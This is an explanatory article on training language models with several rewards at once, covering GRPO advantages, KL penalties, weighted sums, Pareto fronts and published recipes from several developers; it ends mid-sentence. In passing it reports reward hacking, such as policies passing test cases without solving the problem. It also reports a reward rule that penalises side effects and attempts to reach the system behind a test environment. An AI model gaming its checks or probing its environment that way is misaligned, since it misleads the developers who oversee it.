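# Training language models on several rewards at once: fixed weighted sums, where they mislead, and the alternatives

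## What does it mean to train a language model on several rewards at once?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers first train the model to predict trillions of tokens of existing text, then to imitate good answers to instructions. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, note that after those two stages a model can still produce harmful answers or struggle with mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In this setting researchers call the model the policy, meaning a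 probability distribution over the responses to a prompt.

Language models have often been trained on a single reward, typically for accuracy. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards several rewards, because users also expect safety, coherence, efficiency and other qualities. Each quality is an objective, and each reward scores a response on one objective.

Training on several rewards is difficult because the model has only one set of parameters. An update that makes answers shorter may also make them worse, so somebody has to decide how much of one quality is worth giving up for another. The usual method settles this before training starts by multiplying each reward by a fixed weight and adding the results. This is called a static weighted sum. It is one kind of scalarisation, which is any rule that turns several rewards into one number for training to maximise.

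### One prompt through one training step

Suppose a prompt asks for the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2 hours 15 minutes. The correct answer is 80 km/h. The developer wants answers to be correct and short, where short means fewer than 100 tokens.

The step begins by sampling several responses, called rollouts, from the current policy. The rollouts for one prompt form a group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), used 64 per question, but four are enough to follow the arithmetic. The four differ because the policy samples each token from a probability distribution. The first response reaches 80 in two lines, and the second reaches 80 after a page of double-checking. The third is short and gives 83.7 because it treats 2 hours 15 minutes as 2.15 hours. The fourth makes the same mistake in a long response.

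Each rollout receives one reward for correctness and one for brevity, and the weighted sum combines them into a score. A score of 0.75 might be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one, so the algorithm computes an advantage, which is how much better the rollout scored than a baseline. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, about as large as the policy, that learns to predict future reward. GRPO saves a lot of memory by dropping that network and using the average score of the rollout's group as the baseline.

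The parameters are then updated so that a response with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely, while an advantage of zero has no effect (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In its standard form, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the misread time and the harmless opening words in the third rollout get the same downward push. The pressure concentrates on the tokens that caused the difference in reward only over many rollouts.

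Clipping limits how far a single batch of rollouts can move the policy. For each token, the algorithm divides the probability under the updated policy by the probability under the policy that generated the rollout. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing once this ratio rises above a set range around 1, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once it falls below that range. Clipping matters when developers reuse a batch for several updates. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the ratio was still 1 at each update and clipping had no effect.

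The rewards only rank rollouts the policy has already written, and the policy never sees an example of a good answer. If all four rollouts ran past 100 tokens, the brevity reward would not distinguish between them.

### Where the rewards come from

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of reward: rules, trained reward models, and language models acting as judges.

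The train question needs only rules, one to compare the final number with 80 and another to count tokens. Rules can also run a program against its tests or check that an output follows a template. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model to call external software tools. One rule gave a format reward of 1 if the output had the required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise. Another compared the tool names and parameters with the correct ones and gave a reward from −3 to 3, so even two rules on a single task can have quite different scales. Rules are precise but become unreliable outside their domain. For example, a policy may learn to pass the test cases without solving the problem.

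Politeness has no such check, and here developers usually train a reward model. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A network, typically a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, then learns scores that predict those choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\right)}}$$

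Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the annotator chose, $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected, and $R$ the reward model's score. Scores of 2 and 1 predict that annotators choose the first response 73% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Only the difference enters the formula, so the absolute level of a learned reward carries no information about quality. *DeepSeekMath* makes a related argument for GRPO, which only compares responses to the same question and so suits a reward model trained on such comparisons.

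An AI judge is a general language model instructed to grade responses. It often uses a rubric, a list of criteria for the specific prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. It lists "exactly five distinct artifacts" as a hard rule and clear, well-organised writing as a softer principle. Another template in the same book gives positive criteria weights from 1 to 5 and common mistakes weights of −1 or −2. So a single reward from an AI judge can itself contain a weighted sum, with weights that a language model chose.

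The rewards also differ in their errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but biased, for instance towards the judge's own style of response. Noise tends to average out over a large dataset, but a consistent bias remains, and training will push the policy towards it.

### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

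All these rewards stand in for something the developer cares about. A policy trained hard enough on a stand-in finds bad responses that score well, a failure known as reward hacking. Lambert reproduces a result from Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of human preferences in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one model and used the other only to evaluate it. Gains in the first model's score carried over to the second's for roughly the first 150,000 training samples but not after that, although both models had learned from the same kind of data.

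The common defence is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, lightly simplified, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

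where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model, and $r$ is the reward. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The second average is the KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets its price. If the policy writes a certain response twice as often as the reference did, that response contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the average. At the value *DeepSeekMath* used, $\beta = 0.04$, the charge is about 0.028. The whole average is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

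According to Shen and colleagues, this penalty helps because a reward model learns from finite data. As the policy moves further from the reference, it writes more responses unlike any in that data, and the reward model's scores are least reliable on those responses. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate. Lambert describes it as the most popular safeguard in training from human feedback as of 2026. However, DAPO, a GRPO variant for long reasoning, drops the penalty on the grounds that such training should move the policy far from its starting point.

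PPO-style training usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO adds it to the training loss as a separate term, so the advantage reflects the rewards alone. Either way, the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ acts as one more fixed weight, and closeness to the reference model is one more objective. So even training on a single reward means balancing two objectives.

### The weighted sum and the GRPO advantage

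Let a group contain $G$ rollouts, numbered $j = 1, \dots, G$, and let there be $n$ objectives. Write $r_{k,j}$ for the reward of rollout $j$ on objective $k$. The developer gives each objective a priority weight $w_k$ that says how much it matters. The combined score of rollout $j$ is

$$s_j = w_1 r_{1,j} + w_2 r_{2,j} + \dots + w_n r_{n,j}$$

GRPO then centres and scales the scores within the group:

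$$A_j = \frac{s_j - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} s_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(s_i - \mu)^2}$$

$A_j$ is the advantage of rollout $j$, $\mu$ is the mean of the group's scores, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. The index $i$ runs over the rollouts.

For the train question, suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, and the developer weights correctness at 0.75 and brevity at 0.25. The weighted scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.395.

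| Rollout | Correctness | Brevity | Combined score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: answers 80, short | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +1.26 |
| 2: answers 80, long | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.63 |
| 3: answers 83.7, short | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.63 |
| 4: answers 83.7, long | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.26 |

The update makes both correct answers more likely, with twice as strong a push for the short one. The advantages of the correct rollouts sum to 1.90 and those of the short rollouts to 0.63, so the push towards correctness is three times the push towards brevity, the same ratio as their weights. The ratios match here because each reward splits the group in half. When one reward varies more than another, normalisation can distort the balance.

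Rollout 1 ranks highest and rollout 4 lowest under any positive weights, but the weights determine where rollouts 2 and 3 fall between them. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, rollouts 2 and 3 both score the group mean, so their advantage is zero and training reinforces a long correct answer no more than a short wrong one. With 0.25 for correctness and 0.75 for brevity, training reinforces the short wrong answer and suppresses the long correct one. Doubling both weights doesn't change the advantages, because the standard deviation doubles too.

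Advantages can be confusing to compare across papers because Shen and colleagues divide by $G$ inside the square root, as above, while Liu and colleagues divide by $G - 1$ in their numerical examples. Dividing by $G - 1$ shrinks the advantages in the table to ±1.10 and ±0.55 but keeps their order and proportions. If every rollout in a group gets the same score, the numerator and $\sigma$ are both zero. Implementations handle this by adding a small constant to $\sigma$ or skipping the group, and in either case the rewards contribute nothing to the update from that prompt.

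### Comparing outcomes without choosing weights

Rollout 1 Pareto-dominates the others, meaning it is at least as good as each of them on both objectives and better on at least one. This comparison needs no weights. Rollouts 2 and 3 do not dominate each other, so ranking them requires a judgement about which objective matters more.

The same idea applies to whole models, with average results over many prompts in place of single rewards. Suppose four training runs produce these models:

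| Model | Share of answers correct | Share of answers short |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 |

B dominates D, so there is no reason to want D if only these two objectives matter. None of A, B and C dominates another. They make up the Pareto front of this set, the outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The front depends on which candidates are compared, and another training run might well produce a model that dominates all four.

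Hypervolume is a common single-number measure of how good a front is. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the volume of the region that a set of models dominates, measured from a reference point no better than any model in the set on any objective. With two objectives, the volume is an area. If the reference point is (0, 0), model A dominates a rectangle of area 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. B adds the part of its rectangle that lies above A's, 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and C adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The total is 0.63, and D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's. A new model at (0.8, 0.6) would add 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is its hypervolume contribution.

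The hypervolume depends on the reference point. Removing B from the front lowers the total of 0.63 by 0.12, or 19%. If the reference point moves to (0.3, 0.2), the total falls to 0.24, but B still contributes 0.12, which is now half. Hypervolumes measured from different reference points therefore shouldn't be compared, and a paper's choice of reference point can make middling compromises look more or less valuable. Some papers instead report the average score across a front. Lu and colleagues do this in one of their comparisons, but caution that better averages do not guarantee a better front.

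### Several criteria or several people

The phrase "diverse human preferences" has two meanings in this literature. Liu and colleagues use it for criteria such as accuracy, format and length, which one person can hold all at once. Someone who asks about a train may want a correct and brief answer, and may be able to say roughly how much extra length they would accept for a more reliable one. A set of weights is a reasonable, if crude, way to record that trade-off.

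Several rewards can also represent people who want different things. A commuter wants just "80 km/h", while a pupil revising for an exam wants the working. Both answers are correct, and measuring correctness and brevity more carefully won't settle which is better, because the two people would weight them differently.

A reward model that pools everyone's choices hides this disagreement. Suppose that six people in ten prefer the bare answer and four prefer the working. The Bradley–Terry formula turns a 60% preference into a score difference of about 0.41 in favour of the bare answer. Lambert derives the policy that exactly maximises reward minus the KL penalty. This policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference model wrote the two answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy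 gives the bare answer about 98% of the time, even though only 60% of people prefer it. The 98% figure is only an illustration, because real training stops short of the exact optimum and GRPO rescales the rewards. But collecting more votes would not help the pupil, because it would only establish the 60% more precisely.

The two meanings require different kinds of policy. Lu and colleagues divide earlier work in much the same way. Some methods train a policy that users can steer towards their own weights when they use it. Others, including their own, train one policy to do well on several criteria in a single run. A policy trained in the second way can balance correctness against brevity very well and still give the commuter and the pupil the same answer.

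## How do developers combine rewards today?

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for training assistants on human preferences, had one learned reward, trained on annotators' rankings of responses. The annotators did any balancing of helpfulness against truthfulness or harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, asked them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. Changing the balance meant rewriting the instructions and collecting new labels. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, says the risks of compressing preferences into one coarse score include reward hacking and the loss of other abilities.

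For *Llama 2*, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used only one of the two scores for any given response (Touvron et al., 2023). The reward was the safety score if the prompt was of a kind likely to provoke unsafe answers or if the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. Because this rule chooses between the scores instead of adding them, it doesn't set how much helpfulness can make up for a loss of safety, and a response with a safety score of 0.14 gets no credit for being helpful.

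In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues trained separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness in long answers, and combined their scores in a weighted sum. They found that a higher weight on relevance produced shorter answers. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI had an AI model judge whether short statements about a response were true, such as that a refusal lectured the user. They fitted weights on these judgments so that good responses in a small set of examples outranked bad ones, then added the weighted sum to an ordinary helpfulness score.

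### Which prompts get which rewards

Developers still add rewards together or switch between them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one of the simplest published sums. For an experimental model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave equal weight to a reward for a correct answer and a reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek added a third reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read.

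R1's last stage of reinforcement learning also covered ordinary requests. The published formula adds a reasoning reward, a general reward and a language reward, but in practice a mathematics question gets a rule-based score and no helpfulness score. DeepSeek also assigned each general prompt to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and the dataset determined which reward model scored the response. As in Llama 2, DeepSeek did not add the helpfulness and safety scores together.

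Later developers also choose rewards by task, including DeepSeek (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025), Moonshot (*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, 2026), Z.ai (*GLM-5*, 2026), Alibaba (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025) and NVIDIA (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026).

| Model | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks | Order of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Correctness, format, language consistency | Helpfulness or safety reward model, format, language consistency | Rules first, preference rewards at the end |
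| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Correctness, length penalty, language consistency | AI judge with a rubric for each prompt | One mixed stage |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Correctness, length budget | AI judges with several rubrics | Text and image tasks together |
| *GLM-5* | Correctness, as pass or fail | Rules, reward models and AI judges | Reasoning, tool use, general tasks, then distillation |
| Qwen3 | Rules, or a judge with a reference answer | Reward model without a reference answer | Reasoning, then general tasks |
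| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | A verifier for each environment | Reward model | One joint stage |

The columns overlap. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot had already combined checkable rewards with grades that the model gave its own outputs using a rubric. For K2.5, Moonshot also added AI judges to the checkable rewards for tasks such as coding and search. The judges score qualities such as helpfulness and the right level of detail. Z.ai mixes rules, trained reward models and AI judges for GLM-5's general tasks, partly because AI judges are harder to exploit than trained reward models but give noisier scores.

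When each prompt has its own rewards, the number of prompts of each kind also acts as a weight. Standard GRPO rescales scores within each group, so multiplying every reward on mathematics prompts by ten would leave their advantages unchanged, while doubling the number of mathematics prompts would roughly double their contribution to training. Z.ai kept GLM-5's reasoning mixture roughly balanced across mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools. *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* give a variant of the advantage that subtracts the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, so a task with larger rewards gets larger updates.

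The penalty for drifting from a reference model also varies. For R1, DeepSeek set its coefficient to 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty only restrained drift since the last replacement. With V3.2, DeepSeek found that some domains, including mathematics, could do better with a weak penalty or none. Z.ai removed the penalty from GLM-5's reasoning stage to speed up improvement.

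### How developers handle length

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so many training recipes include a reward or penalty for length, which can reduce accuracy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a length constraint held back the model's performance. DeepSeek also trained an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker length penalty. It scored higher on several benchmarks but used more tokens. The weaker penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because DeepSeek also trained the variant only on reasoning data and added material on mathematical proofs.

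Moonshot observed a different problem. Models trained under a rigid token budget often could not make use of extra tokens later, and cut their reasoning short even on hard problems. Its answer for Kimi was a method called Toggle, which alternates between two rewards every $m$ training iterations:

- In one phase, the reward is the ordinary task reward, and the model may write up to the maximum length.
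- In the other phase, a response over its token budget gets zero, but only if the group's average accuracy on that prompt has reached a threshold $\lambda$.

The budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct responses to the same prompt, measured once at the start of training. So a prompt that needs long reasoning gets a larger budget, and a prompt that the model usually gets wrong has none. On an earlier model, K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25–30% on average with a negligible effect on performance. Moonshot's description omits the values of $\lambda$, $m$ and the percentile.

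*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training NVIDIA's model to follow constraints. The main length penalty applies only to responses whose reward is at or below their group's mean. It starts at 32,768 tokens and grows over the next 16,384 to a maximum of 0.25. This discourages long responses that earn no more than average, without penalizing thorough ones that earn more. Late in the run, the developers also added a small length term.

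DeepSeek's next model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), offers three levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for these levels, each with a different length penalty and maximum length. Users who choose a level therefore also choose one of three trade-offs that DeepSeek set during training.

### One stage, several stages or several teachers

Developers disagree about whether to train on all the rewards at once. R1's last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek included general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Wang and colleagues say that adding preference rewards later also protects reasoning skills, which are fragile at first, and that learned preference rewards became feasible only after training on rule-based rewards had made those skills solid.

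But a later stage can also undo what an earlier one taught. DeepSeek gave this as a reason for merging reasoning, tool use and general alignment into one stage for V3.2, which in its view balanced the domains well. For V4 it dropped the mixed stage. It trained specialists in separate domains, each with its own rewards, and then trained a single student model to imitate them. The student writes a response, and training moves its next-token probabilities closer to those of the specialists. The loss to be minimised is

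$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist number $i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between them. V4 had more than ten specialists. The weighted sum is still there, but it now runs over teachers. DeepSeek says that the weights $w_i$ typically reflect each specialist's relative importance, without giving values.

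NVIDIA moved from separate stages toward joint training during 2026. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a stage with checkable rewards, then one for software engineering, then one for human preferences. Software engineering had its own stage because its rollouts are slow and would have held up the rest. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) put safety, chat and instruction following into the same stage as mathematics and code, and Nemotron 3.5 trained on checkable and preference rewards jointly. GLM-5 kept its stages but ended with distillation from earlier checkpoints, to recover skills that later stages had eroded. These models differ in size, data and much else, so the developers' choices are weak evidence for either approach.

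### The weights that developers publish

The accounts of post-training for V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 list the rewards but not their weights. Smaller projects are sometimes more open. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions in other languages from English documents. The model's developers used one reward for answering in the right language and two for correct answers grounded in the documents, each between 0 and 1. They first weighted all three rewards at 1, then cut the language reward's weight to 0.5 so that that reward wouldn't dominate early training and make the model neglect the evidence.

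They also added a length reward with no coefficient, which amounts to a weight of 1, twice that of language. That weight is a poor guide to how much length matters here, because the reward equals 1 for answers of up to 3,500 characters and falls by 0.0001 for each further character. An answer of 4,500 characters loses only 0.1, and if every answer in a group is under the limit, the length reward has no influence on the update.

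A weight can also be zero. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training Nemotron 3 Ultra to write olympiad proofs, takes most of its reward design from DeepSeek but sets the weights to $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which removes the reward for the model's analysis of its own proof.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* describes a tool-use run in which the reward is normally the share $c$ of required criteria that the model meets, minus a term for forbidden content. If the model causes a side effect that nobody asked for, the reward becomes $0.25c - 0.25$. A model that meets every criterion but also deletes an unrelated file therefore earns 0, the same as one that meets none and does no harm. An attempt to reach the system behind the test environment earns −0.25, however much of the task the model completed. Under this rule, a model that causes a side effect can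 never earn a positive reward, whereas in a plain weighted sum enough task success could outweigh the penalty.

### LongCat-Flash's mixture

Meituan, a Chinese technology company, has published a more complete recipe for its model LongCat-Flash. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model on four kinds of task in a single run.

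| Task | Main reward | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correct final answer | Length |
| Code | Program works when checked | Length |
| Instruction following | Rule-based check of explicit constraints | Rubric |
| General writing | Rubric | Reward model, length |

For the rubric reward, an AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is a weighted average of the marks. If the response fails an essential criterion, the rubric reward is 0. The reward model scores overall quality, including fluency and coherence, and the developers rescale its output to between 0 and 1.

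The length reward compares each response with the average length of the base model's successful answers to the same prompt. Responses below that length get a reward of 1, and above it the reward falls quadratically, so small overruns reduce it much less than large ones. Hard problems that the base model could solve only with long answers therefore have a higher threshold than easy ones.

Bai and colleagues normalise and decorrelate these rewards, then add them up without priority weights. They protect the main objective with gates. When the rubric reward is below 0.5, the reward model's score cannot exceed the rubric reward, and a similar cap applies to length when the main reward is below 0.5.

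Suppose one response scores 0.4 on the rubric, 0.9 from the reward model and 1.0 for length, while another scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A plain sum ranks the first higher, by 2.3 to 2.1. The gates lower the first response's other two scores to 0.4, so its total drops to 1.2 and the second ranks higher. The cut-off is abrupt, though. A reward-model score of 0.9 falls to 0.49 if the rubric score is 0.49, but stays at 0.9 if the rubric score is 0.50.

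In mathematics, where the main reward is 0 for a wrong answer, a short wrong answer gets no credit for being short. The recipe is less clear about instruction following, because its list of rewards for that task doesn't include length but its description of the gates mentions a length reward there.

### Why the weighted sum became the default

The standard algorithms need a single number. Shen and colleagues trace the methods from REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm, through PPO to GRPO, and all of them maximise the average of one scalar reward. In its simplest form, the direction in which training moves the parameters is

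$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward $R$ sets how far to move along it. $R$ has to be a single number, so developers must first combine a list of rewards into one. A weighted sum does this without changing the algorithm, which is why DeepSeek could add the language reward to R1 and keep using GRPO.

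When the reward is a weighted sum, $R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, the direction of the update is the same weighted sum of the directions for the individual rewards. The developer gets this combined direction from a single pass through the model. Computing the directions separately would take a pass for each reward, and storing them would take memory proportional to the size of the model. The update is exactly this weighted sum under the simple formula above, but GRPO's rescaling alters it.

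Adding the rewards takes almost no extra compute, since the developer has to compute each of them anyway. The weights also seem easy to interpret as exchange rates between objectives, and a developer can change a rate by editing one number.

Models don't always respond to reward weights as intended. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to produce diagrams of business processes, weighting three aspects of quality 3:1:1. The model went from mostly following the rules for such diagrams to mostly breaking them, and produced similar, poor outputs whatever the input. A Qwen model responded only partly to the weights. The paper suggests that the smaller Llama model may have had little room to move from its starting point to a better solution. With two models and one narrow task, it's hard to tell how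 much of the failure came from the weights and how much from the model.

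## Which trade-offs can a fixed weighted sum reach?

When the Pareto front is non-convex, a fixed weighted sum can't reach some good trade-offs, whatever weights the developer picks. This is a common objection to fixed weights. Lu and colleagues write that a weighted sum with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts", and give this as one of their reasons for changing the weights during training. Whether the objection applies to a language model depends on what the model can represent and on whether the developer cares about average rewards or about each response.

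### Why no weights favour the compromise

Suppose a policy can answer the train question in three ways, and one reward scores detail while the other scores brevity. A full worked explanation (A) scores (1, 0), the bare answer (B) scores (0, 1), and the answer with a partial explanation (C) scores (0.4, 0.4). No response dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front of this set.

Let $w$ be the weight on detail and $1-w$ the weight on brevity. The weighted scores are $w$ for A, $1-w$ for B and 0.4 for C. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so C never comes first.

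The general argument is geometric. Plot detail on one axis and brevity on the other. For given weights, all outcomes with the same weighted score lie on a straight line. The weights fix the slope of the line, and a higher score moves it up and to the right. The best outcome is the last one the line touches as it leaves the set. With more than two objectives the line becomes a hyperplane, and one that touches a set while leaving the whole set on one side is a supporting hyperplane. In symbols, an outcome $v^*$ in the set $V$ has the highest weighted score exactly when

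$$w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_n v_n \;\le\; w_1 v^*_1 + \dots + w_n v^*_n \quad \text{for every } v \text{ in } V$$

C can have the highest weighted sum only if A and B both score no higher than C, which means $w_1 \le 0.4(w_1+w_2)$ and $w_2 \le 0.4(w_1+w_2)$. Adding the two gives $w_1+w_2 \le 0.8(w_1+w_2)$, which is impossible for positive weights. C fails because it lies below the straight line from A to B. If C scored (0.6, 0.6) instead, it would lie above that line and, with weights that sum to 1, come first for any $w_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

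A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, every boundary point of a convex set has a supporting hyperplane, and at a Pareto-optimal point the hyperplane's weights can all be zero or positive. A weighted sum can therefore reach the whole front of a convex set. Three separate points do not form a convex set, but a policy can also choose among them at random.

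### Why averages fill in the dent

Training maximises the average reward, and a policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both objectives. The averages that policies can reach form a triangle with corners at A, B and C. Its front is the edge from A to B, and C lies below it. Any policy that sometimes gives C could improve both averages by splitting C's probability evenly between A and B. If the developer cares about averages, C is correctly excluded under the weighted sum.

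The same holds for any number of responses and objectives. Choosing between two policies with probabilities $t$ and $1-t$ mixes their average rewards in the same proportions, so the averages that unrestricted policies can reach form a convex set. A single language model can represent this mixture, because a mixture of two distributions over responses is itself a distribution over responses, which next-token probabilities can express.

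*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) concludes that if random policies are acceptable, the policies that are best for some weighted sum, together with mixtures of them, cover every Pareto-optimal average. Developers need a method that can find the dented parts of a front only if they rule out random policies and also have preferences that a weighted sum can't express. Lu and colleagues cite this survey to support their claim, but the survey limits the failure to deterministic policies.

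The mixtures in that survey choose one policy at the start and then follow it. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set of outcomes is also convex for stationary policies, which choose each action at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Researchers had believed for over a decade that this set was not convex, and had criticized weighted sums for missing parts of it.

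Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, add that for stochastic policies the set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. They show that positive weights find all the Pareto-optimal policies and no others. If a weight is zero, a policy that isn't Pareto-optimal can also maximize the sum. For example, if brevity, the second score, has zero weight, a rambling explanation that scores (1, 0) ties with a tighter one that scores (1, 0.3).

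### When each response matters

The even mixture of A and B has good average scores, but each user gets only one response, so half of them get no explanation and the other half get a long one. A user who wants a bit of both would prefer C.

Suppose the value of a response is the smaller of its two rewards. A developer can average each reward first and then apply this rule to the averages, which gives the scalarised expected return, $f(\mathbb{E}[r])$, where $f$ is the rule and $r$ is the list of rewards. Alternatively, the developer can apply the rule to each response and then average the results, which gives the expected scalarised return, $\mathbb{E}[f(r)]$.

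| Policy | Average rewards | Scalarised expected return | Expected scalarised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Even mixture of A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The mixture scores higher on the first measure, and C scores higher on the second. For a weighted sum, the two measures are always equal, because averaging before or after summing gives the same result. A weighted sum therefore can't rank C above the mixture.

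Such preferences are reasonable. Roijers and colleagues point out that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, even if the average outcome is good. They also describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the third because it partly satisfies two sets of clients.

The answer can change when choices are repeated. In another of their examples, adapted from earlier work by White, an agent repeatedly chooses among rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two beats always taking the third if each step's reward counts for more than half as much as the previous step's. A user who asks only one question doesn't get this benefit.

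This failure of the weighted sum is easy to fix in language-model training. The rewards usually arrive once per response, so the developer can replace the sum with another function before GRPO computes the advantages. In a group containing A, B and C once each, an equally weighted sum gives advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Taking the smaller of each response's two rewards instead gives −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, so training favors C. The gates in Meituan's recipe for LongCat-Flash also apply a non-linear rule to each response. Changing the weights during training would not help C, because it scores below A or B at every setting.

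### Small changes in weight can produce large changes in behaviour

Even for averages, a weighted sum can reach a trade-off that no choice of weight singles out. With $w$ slightly above 0.5, the best policy always gives A, and with $w$ slightly below 0.5, it always gives B. At exactly 0.5, A, B and every mixture of the two have the same score, so the even mixture is one of the best policies, but training on this score does not favour it over the others.

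Lu, Herman and Yu attribute the narrow range of trade-offs that weighted sums reach in practice to this instability and to most algorithms' bias toward deterministic policies. Almost every choice of weights leads to a corner of the polytope. Reaching a policy along an edge requires exact weights, which developers don't know in advance, and a tiny error leads to a corner instead.

Finding the exact weights doesn't solve the problem. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) links maximising the lowest average reward to a weighted sum with particular weights, the ones that minimise the best achievable weighted score. In the example, that score is the larger of $w$ and $1-w$, which is lowest at $w = 0.5$. A and B tie at that weight, so maximising the weighted sum doesn't determine which to pick.

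The KL penalty removes the tie. The optimal policy has the same form as in the example of the commuter and the pupil, with the weighted score $s(x,y)$ as the reward:

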